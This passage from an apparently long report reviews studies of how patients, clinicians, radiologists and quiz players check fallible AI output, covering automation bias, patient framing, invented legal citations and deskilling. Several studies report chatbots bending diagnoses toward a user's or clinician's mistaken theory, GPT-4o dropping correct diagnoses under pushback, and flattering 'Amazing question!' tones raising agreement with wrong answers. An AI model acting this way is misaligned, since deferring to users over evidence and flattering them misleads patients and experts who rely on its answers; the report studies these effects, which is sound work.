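The chance that a chatbot's output is wrong, p in the checking rule, depends partly on what the user types, but the rule treats p as a property of the system alone. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, two participants sent very similar messages, quoted in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One described the "worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room. Neither participant could have known that the choice of adjective might matter, and neither saw the other's reply.

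*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first, unsorted account and the organized case description in a typical medical test of an LLM. Users at home have to decide which facts to include, which someone has already done for a test case, so they can leave out a warning sign before the model has a well-defined problem to solve.

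Users also say things that mislead the model. Several participants in Bean and colleagues' study asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which directed the chatbot towards one explanation. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how much harm a patient's own theory can do. A language model, GPT-4o-Mini, played the patient, so no people took part. The study used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Six models, including GPT-4o-Mini itself, each played the adviser, which chose one of four answers after three rounds of conversation.

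In the standard version, the simulated patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed in one of the wrong answers, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest without leaving it out. The adviser's accuracy fell in all six models:

| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
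| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's theory, which they take as a sign that the theory had swayed the models. This is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy. Each case had three wrong answers, so a third of random errors would match the patient's theory. The researchers had also chosen the most plausible wrong answer as the theory, and a model might choose that answer even if the patient hadn't suggested it.

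Switching off the models' randomness did not prevent the loss, as one would expect if the error is systematic. Instructions to watch for the patient's bias helped only a little and not consistently. Passing the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, worked much better. It made the diagnosis without having talked to the patient, and accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 39 points for most models. Part of this gain may come from o1-mini's stronger reasoning, since its developer designed it for such problems. A user could try something similar by opening a new chat and describing the symptoms without mentioning any theory, but Zuo and colleagues did not test this.

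These percentages are not a reliable guide to real patients, because Zuo and colleagues deliberately simulated a strong and persistent belief, and all six models are now old. When Bean and colleagues reran their own experiment with a language model in place of each participant, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real ones, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how difficult real people would find it. Zuo and colleagues' simulation shows that a patient's theory can mislead a model, but how often this happens at home is unknown.

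### Do newer models solve the problem?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model they tested. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI responded, citing internal data, that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. One of the researchers replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

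Neither side can cite a published repeat of the experiment with real users and 2026 models. The Oxford team plans similar studies over time and in other countries and languages. Most of the newer evidence comes from testing models without users, so it cannot show whether people now give the models better information or choose better among their suggestions.

The results from those tests are mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, gave 45 cases to 16 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, other medical care and self-care 78% of the time, but newer models were not better overall. Taking the least urgent of a model's repeated answers raised accuracy by four points, which suggests that the models often recommended more care than necessary. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study instead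 tended to choose less care than necessary.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models, GPT-5.5 and two others, on patients' questions about breathing problems. All three answered many questions accurately and safely, with GPT-5.5 doing best, but all three also underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts with ordinary messages from patients, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributed part of the failure reported in an earlier test to its exam-style format.

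*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined everyday use. In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 1,252 ChatGPT users donated their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations up to February 2026. The researchers rated the answers to health questions both in isolation and in light of what the model could have known about the user, because the same advice may be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. The share of high-risk answers rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

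This does not prove that GPT-5.1 gives worse advice than GPT-3.5. Users were not randomly assigned to models, and they may bring more serious questions to a chatbot as they come to trust it. If so, the risk per conversation could rise even if better models give better answers to each question. A provider that tests only the questions users used to ask would not detect this increase.

### Judging an answer by reading it

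Even users who describe a problem well have to judge the reply. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which MIT Media Lab researchers showed 300 people answers to common medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and others from an AI system. Doctors had verified some of the AI answers as accurate, while other AI answers contained errors or inappropriate recommendations. The participants did not know the source of any answer.

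In one study, members of the public rated accurate AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers on every measure of trust and satisfaction. They rated inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing, or more willing, to follow them. Some of the inaccurate advice would have led them to seek unnecessary care or try unsafe treatments.

The headline claim that people trust AI more than doctors even when it is wrong slightly overstates these results, because the inaccurate AI answers were rated about the same as the doctors' answers overall. Judging by the ratings, readers generally preferred accurate AI answers to inaccurate ones, so they may have noticed some differences in quality. But this would not help someone at home, who sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The AI answers were also more thorough and easier to understand than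 the doctors' posts, and an inaccurate answer could still be both.

People rate advice quite differently when they know who is giving it. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at an ear, nose and throat clinic, found that patients' median confidence rating was 5 for a doctor's recommendation and 2 for a language model's. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, also found experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Most of this evidence concerns what people intend to do, and they may act differently when only the chatbot is available. Still, it fits with the MIT result, since people can be wary of AI in general and find nothing suspicious in a particular answer.

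The clinic's patients also rated language models higher for ease of understanding (median 5) than for medical accuracy (median 4), so they evidently distinguished between the two. However, a rating of 4 cannot be converted into an expected error rate, so the survey does not show whether these patients expected too many errors or too few.

Measured error rates are also hard for users to apply. Telegraph India describes an audit published in *BMJ Open*, in which researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok questions on five health topics. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. They found 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. But they had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the results don't mean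 that half of all health answers are problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, so users have more reason to doubt an answer about stem cells than one about vaccines.

The chatbots in the audit gave nearly all their answers in a confident tone, with few caveats. A general disclaimer would not have helped much, because a reader who knows that some answers are wrong still has to find out which. The references were also of limited use, since none of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list and the average completeness score was only 40%.

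Even if every reference is genuine, a reader cannot see what the chatbot has left out. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 clinical questions and told them to support their answers with original studies. They compared the citations with those in Cochrane reviews, which systematically gather and assess the studies on a medical question. On average, a reply cited 39.2% of the studies included in the corresponding review. A short answer does not need every study, so this is not an error rate. But if the missing studies contradict the cited ones, even a reader who opens every link will reach the wrong conclusion.

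### Who checks, and whether it helps

A member of the public can usually look for a second source, and chatbots that search the web often provide links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied whether people do so. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

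Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. For every one of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one website other than an AI tool, while 63 never opened one. Checking varied far more between participants than between questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, so their checks were not concentrated on the wrong answers.

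Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources, and conclude that existing trust strongly influences the decision to check. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so those who checked may have discovered that the chatbot was wrong half the time and trusted chatbots less as a result. The questionnaire asked about chatbots in general, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

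Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The design of the questions may explain much of this. The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and had to write five of the six themselves because current models could answer most of the older difficult ones. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a person who searched could easily find a page with the same error. For example, one question was which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer.

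Mistakes of this kind also occur outside experiments, because a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a popular error from the same pages its user will consult, so those pages are not an independent check. In the earlier example, a reliable link raised the share of errors a member of the public catches from 20% to 60%, but a link to a page with the same mistake would not raise it. An invented court case is easier to expose, though people who represent themselves in court may not know where to look.

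Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and they suggest using these tools to verify answers. Their more detailed analysis gives little support for this advice. Although people who used the tools more did better overall, a given person did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore come from differences between people rather than from the tools. Participants with higher chatbot literacy, measured by how familiar they said they were with various AI terms, were also better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check.

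The experiment also tested the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with the warm version as with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues treat this effect as specific to wrong answers, because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. But the two estimates are almost the same size, so warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. For all answers together, the effect was not statistically significant.

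In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online. Only 19.4% of those who used chatbots for health information had cross-checked it, and 48.4% had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Some people who did not check may have had no need to, because they ignored the answer. The percentages are rough because the survey included only 63 chatbot users.

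### What people would use instead

Hard-to-detect errors are not by themselves a reason to avoid chatbots, because the sources people would otherwise use are often unreliable too. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the control group chose the wrong level of care using their usual sources. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that online health information is often fragmented and inconsistent, and that search results can give prominence to severe but unlikely conditions. A chatbot can at least combine the information and answer follow-up questions.

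Bean and colleagues write on their project's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. Their results support this for naming the condition, but people did equally well with and without a chatbot at choosing the level of care, which probably matters more to a patient's safety. The results might also differ in a country without a free and well-known public health website. Ethan Goh of Stanford University, quoted by CNA, says that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. A randomised trial listed on Syfrah is designed to compare laypeople who use the language model DeepSeek with others who use a search engine, and with their own first guesses.

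Total accuracy alone does not show whether a chatbot helps, because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose 100 people with worrying symptoms rely on their own judgement, and two stay at home with an emergency while 30 go to hospital needlessly. If they use a chatbot instead, three stay at home with an emergency and ten go to hospital needlessly. Errors fall from 32 to 13, but the chatbot does more harm than good if one missed emergency is worse than 20 needless hospital visits.

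The harm an error does also depends on how people use the answer. A patient who reads a chatbot's wrong answer about possible causes while waiting for an appointment will come to little harm if they still go, but may come to serious harm if the answer reassures them into cancelling.

A fallible assistant is most likely to be useful when the user can recognise a good result but couldn't produce one. Someone who struggles to write formal letters can ask a chatbot for a complaint to their landlord, then check whether it describes the broken boiler correctly. If the letter also states a legal deadline, they have to look that up, because the letter will read just as smoothly if the deadline is wrong.

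## What domain experts catch, miss and wrongly reject

Domain experts can check an AI output by working out the answer themselves and comparing the two. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly, an AI system answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases the AI makes five errors, and the doctor disagrees with it on four of them.

However, the doctor also disagrees with 19 of the AI's 95 right answers. A doctor who always keeps their own answer gets 80 cases right, and one who always defers to the AI gets 95. To do better than the AI alone, the doctor has to overrule it more times in the four disagreements where it is wrong than in the 19 where it is right. Overruling it in three of the four and two of the 19 would bring the total to 96. Experts can therefore fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting good advice. Rejecting good advice does more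 damage in this example because the doctor is wrong in most of the disagreements.

In practice, experts' errors are unlikely to be independent of the AI's. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the suggestions were hidden and the main one was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time. Some cases evidently mislead doctors and software in the same way, so a doctor's opinion is a weaker check on the AI in those cases.

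The match rose to 55.8% when the suggestion was visible, but the increase was not statistically significant. With the assistant's help, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the cases were deliberately hard, the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, and one researcher is affiliated with the vendor.

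### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists resist wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

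| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. Experience helped mainly when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

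These figures don't predict how radiologists perform at work. The experiment didn't use a real AI system, and in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases and that no patient depended on the ratings. If very experienced radiologists responded the same way to a system that was wrong 2% of the time, they would rate 81.6% of mammograms correctly overall, compared with 71.3% at the experiment's 30% error rate. But they might respond differently to a system that is almost always right.

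The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects in a similar experiment on ear infections. In Sweden, 259 primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums, first alone and then with invented AI advice, which was wrong for three photographs.

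| Clinical experience | Advice right: accuracy alone | Advice right: with advice | Advice wrong: accuracy alone | Advice wrong: with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

Across all participants, accuracy with AI was 83% when the advice was right and 25% when it was wrong, a gap of 58 percentage points. Wrong advice accounts for only 16 of these points, because accuracy on those three photographs was 41% without it. Right advice accounts for another 16, and the remaining 26 arose because the photographs with wrong advice were harder to begin with. The mammography results may reflect a similar mix of effects, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole fall from 79.7% to 19.8% to wrong suggestions.

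Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong advice misled less experienced physicians more often. But the most experienced physicians' performance fell slightly more than the students' (20 percentage points compared with 18). They still did better with wrong advice because they started from a higher level. The study used only three photographs, too few to say much about which kinds of errors mislead whom, and participants saw the same pictures twice in quick succession.

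Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists using a commercial AI system and errors it had actually made. The radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI had raised a false alarm in half of the scans. Without AI, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that the falsely flagged vessels were healthy in 19 of 30 ratings. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced radiologists were certain that the vessels were healthy in 19 ratings both with and without AI.

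This result is more encouraging for experts than the mammography study's, although each group had only three people. The tasks also differed. A false alarm on a brain scan marks a particular spot, where a neuroradiologist can look and recognise a normal loop in a vessel, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion that can only be checked by reading the mammogram again. Sánchez proposes that AI helps clinicians most when they can check its output easily, but no study has tested this directly.

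The best evidence on breast screening in practice comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no higher with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Some radiologists in the trial may well have followed wrong AI suggestions, but not often enough to cancel out the benefit.

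### Errors that leave nothing to inspect

Experts seem to be much worse at noticing what an AI system has missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten professional mammogram readers judged a set of screening cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Among the cancers that the tool had missed, the median share that readers found dropped from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Among the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, however, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

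A reader can inspect a false alarm and dismiss it, but a missed cancer could be anywhere in the image. Readers also spent less time on cases with fewer marks from the tool, a median of 25 seconds for cases with none and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The test set was unusual because the tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening. Still, the drop suggests that an expert should search the whole image before looking at the AI's marks.

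An expert who sees one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays showed that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even a doctor who knows sepsis well can judge only whether a particular alert fits a particular patient.

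Sánchez describes a similar problem with a program that selected US patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less is spent on the care of Black patients than on that of equally ill white patients, the program systematically passed over Black patients who needed help. Each score can look reasonable to the doctor who reads it, but researchers found the error by comparing the records of almost 50,000 patients.

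### Rejecting good advice

In the eardrum experiment, participants gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice 174 times. Far more often, they gave a wrong diagnosis despite right advice, which happened roughly 790 times, or in about 17% of the cases where the advice was right. (The paper's count of individual decisions puts this at 1,030, which does not match its accuracy figures.) The AI was right on 18 of the 21 photographs (86%), so participants had many more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. Even the most experienced physicians, who reached 80% accuracy with AI, would have scored higher by always copying it.

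*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants read tutors' praise of a student and judged whether it was effective, for example because it credited the student's effort. Everyone first completed a short lesson on the subject. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. The table shows the results when participants saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.

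| | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The novices followed the AI more, so they accepted more of its errors but benefited more from its right answers. If both groups kept these habits, the tutors would do better than the novices only with an AI that was wrong more than about 43% of the time. When the AI also gave written reasons, people took longer and followed it more, whether it was right or wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate.

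Chen and colleagues describe this as a paradox of expertise, but the tutors were no better than the novices at the task without AI. Their average age was 22, and the lesson may have removed whatever advantage they had. The study therefore shows what can happen when people have a professional background but no greater skill at the task. It is weaker evidence about radiologists who do read scans better than laypeople. The statistical test also showed no clear difference in how much the AI improved each group's accuracy.

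Physicians sometimes fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, though the trial did not test this.

Rejecting good advice can do harm that nobody notices for years. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 British women whose later health was known. The researchers replaced one of the two usual readers with AI, and 22 human readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. These readers correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancer was found before or at the next screening. Those decisions were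 wrong in hindsight, though the readers may have had no visible reason to agree with the AI at the time.

Radiologists may also be more willing to contradict software than to contradict a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed opinions from either an AI system or another radiologist, and had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. One possible reason is that the AI's errors look stranger to a radiologist than a colleague's do. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

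### Quiz players and their AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have reached by choosing a correct AI suggestion whenever there was one.

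Teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one from the AI. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues call these rates underreliance and overreliance.

The 1.7% is low partly because it covers only teams that already had the right answer. In about half of all decisions, the players had no answer or little confidence in one. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of these cases. If overreliance means accepting any wrong output, it was much more common than 1.7%. The 1.7% also can't be compared with the 66% and 75.5% in the tutoring study, which include mistakes that people would have made anyway. When the players had no idea of the answer, they could hardly have done better, because they were in much the same position as the public.

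Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. One of the strong teams rejected too much good advice, one of the weak teams accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. The evidence is weak because there were only nine teams, but it fits the view that domain expertise and system literacy are separate skills. An employer should not assume its best specialist is also the best person to supervise an AI system.

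Agreement from an AI teammate could also reinforce a mistake. When one of the two AI teammates repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. With practice, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Quiz players find out within moments whether they were right, but radiologists and lawyers rarely do. The questions were also unusual because their writers designed them to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI, which makes it easier for a mixed team to outperform both.

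Gor and colleagues note that records of real decisions by judges or physicians show how often experts depart from an algorithm's advice, but not how they weighed it. A judge's overrides are also hard to score. If a judge releases a defendant whom a risk score predicts will miss the trial, the court soon finds out whether the defendant turns up. But if the judge detains a defendant with a low score, nobody learns whether they would have turned up. A study that counts only released defendants therefore checks the judge's lenient overrides and leaves out the strict ones. The child welfare hotline's data had the same gap.

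### When the model follows the expert

An expert who consults a language model usually describes the case and may add an opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how such an opinion changes the model's answer. They gave 61 published medical cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model saw the case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with the reasoning of a clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

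The expert's reasoning made the models list the right diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although part of that gain may have come from copying the expert's list. The mistaken clinician's reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost no drop for Gemini 3 Pro. The mistaken clinician also recommended harmful next steps, some of which doctors had rated as potentially fatal. Across 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro, in its most thorough setting, repeated 11.1%.

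The clinicians in this experiment were written prompts, so the results do not show how often real doctors mislead a model. Simulated patients with a strong theory had a similar effect in the study by Zuo and colleagues. A doctor is more likely than a patient to have the right theory, but can also argue for a wrong one more persuasively.

This influence makes agreement less informative. In the example at the start of this section, when the doctor and the AI agree, they are wrong about 1.3% of the time. If the AI copied the doctor's opinion in 30% of cases, that error rate would rise to about 8%. The doctor would also feel reassured more often, because the two would disagree less.

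A model that resists wrong corrections can also reject right ones. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute each model's diagnosis. GPT-4o abandoned a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they accepted the correction in only about 27% of cases.

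Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician's message began by admitting a lack of confidence, the three models they tested recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to mistaken reasoning. They also recommend asking easily influenced models for a diagnosis before telling them one's own. The doctor then can't sway the model's first answer, but may be swayed by it. To guard against influence in both directions, a doctor could write down a diagnosis, give the model only the facts of the case, and then compare the two answers. The facts a doctor chooses to mention may still favour one diagnosis, and the doctor may still defer to the model afterwards, as the physicians in the eardrum experiment did even though they had already answered alone.

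### Invented citations and lack of time

The lawyers described earlier, who filed six invented citations, might have needed only 15 minutes to look them up. Damien Charlotin's database of court filings with invented citations includes filings by both lawyers and people who represent themselves. It shows that the problem is real and that legal training does not prevent it. But no such collection can give an error rate, because it leaves out filings in which nobody noticed an invented citation and drafts that lawyers corrected before filing. A rising count could mean that more people are using AI, that they are checking less, or that courts and opponents are checking more.

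The split between lawyers and people representing themselves has the same limitation. Suppose a database held 300 filings by lawyers and 600 by people representing themselves, so that lawyers looked more careful. If lawyers had used AI for 100,000 filings and the others for 400,000, the database would include 3 of every 1,000 AI-assisted filings by lawyers and 1.5 of every 1,000 by the others. Nobody can rule out such a reversal without the real totals. Invented citations in lawyers' filings may also be easier to find, because lawyers more often face an opposing lawyer who looks up the citations.

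Time pressure is a likely reason experts skip checks, but no experiment in this section compared hurried experts with unhurried ones. Kim and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists took 118 seconds per scan with AI and 154 without it. They were no less accurate, so the time saving looks real. But if an employer responds by assigning more scans, radiologists could lose the spare time they need for doubtful ones.

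Experts can reasonably skip some checks. In the earlier example, a check cost the expert 10 and was worthwhile above an error rate of 5.8%. If a heavier workload doubles that cost, the threshold rises to 11%. But even a very busy lawyer should check every citation, because looking one up is a small burden compared with a court's reaction to an invented case.

Pressure can also push experts to act on advice they doubt. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm flagged by the AI, even if they did not believe it was there, because of the possible legal consequences. One radiologist added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about such a flag, and that radiologists then have to justify a different opinion. A patient can therefore have an unnecessary scan even when the radiologist has noticed the AI's error.

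### Losing the skill to check

Experts can check an AI system only as long as they can still do the task without it. The most direct evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

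The 19 endoscopists were experienced, so the drop is unlikely to reflect poor basic training. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be small or very large. Nobody assigned the periods or the patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have been different after the system arrived, for example if doctors began to use it for those most likely to have adenomas. The season or other changes at the centres may also have affected the result. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez found no other study that measured experts' unaided performance after they had used AI, so it is too early to conclude that the same happens in radiology or law.

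Even if the decline is real, patients could benefit from AI overall. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that detected an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI adds that much when it is on and lowers detection by six points when it is off, average detection improves as long as endoscopists use it in more than roughly 30% to 40% of procedures. Patients would be worse off at clinics without the system or on days when it is out of order. Patients whose adenomas the AI misses could also be worse off, because they depend on the endoscopist to notice what the system has not marked.

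Sánchez suggests that hospitals consider auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, and that researchers test whether such audits improve safety. An endoscopy unit could switch the AI off for a random sample of procedures and track the detection rate. This would reveal a decline early and give staff some practice, but if the gains in the trials hold, doctors would find adenomas in 9 to 14 fewer of every 100 patients they examined without AI. Testing doctors on recorded videos would avoid that harm, though endoscopists may search more carefully when they know they are being tested.

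## Warnings, confidence scores and refusals to answer

A radiologist with 40 scans left to read and a clerk with 200 forms to process both need to know which AI outputs to spend their limited time checking. The developer can help by displaying a general warning, attaching a signal such as a confidence score to each output, or having the system decline to answer when its confidence is low.

| Message | What the user learns | What the user needs in order to act on it | Who can use it |
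|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, such as "can make mistakes" | Some outputs are wrong | A way to find out which ones | Experts and trained staff with the means to check |
| Signal about a single case, such as "80%" or an amber light | How likely this output is to be wrong | A threshold for checking or ignoring outputs, and good reason to believe the signal | Trained staff with written thresholds, experts short of time, and members of the public if the signal comes with a recommended action |
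| Abstention | The system has no answer it can safely give | Another source | Anyone who has one |

### General warnings

The warning "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of a system that gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong and one that gets 300 in 1,000 wrong, so users can't get a value of p from it to put into the checking rule.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger warning in four experiments with 131 participants in total. People sorted images into two categories, alone in the first session and with advice from a made-up AI in the second. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to learn from examples, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

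Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told one group that these errors could be obvious to humans, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group, and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 85.9%. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they describe no overall change and a small tendency towards worse performance. The cautioned group benefited slightly less from right advice, and there was no clear sign that wrong advice did them less harm. Only one of the four experiments favoured the instruction.

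Warnings could still be useful despite this result, because both groups knew that errors could occur and differed only in how strongly the researchers had cautioned them. Participants also had only their own uncertain judgement to consult, whereas a warning might prompt a lawyer to check a case-law database.

The experiments also suggest that people are slow to notice when a system gets worse. Participants' trust changed little when the accuracy of the advice fell from 90% to 75%, and did not change much until accuracy had fallen further. An employer that monitors error rates could warn staff much earlier and more precisely. For example, it could tell them that the tool has misread many handwritten dates since Tuesday's update, so they know which outputs to check.

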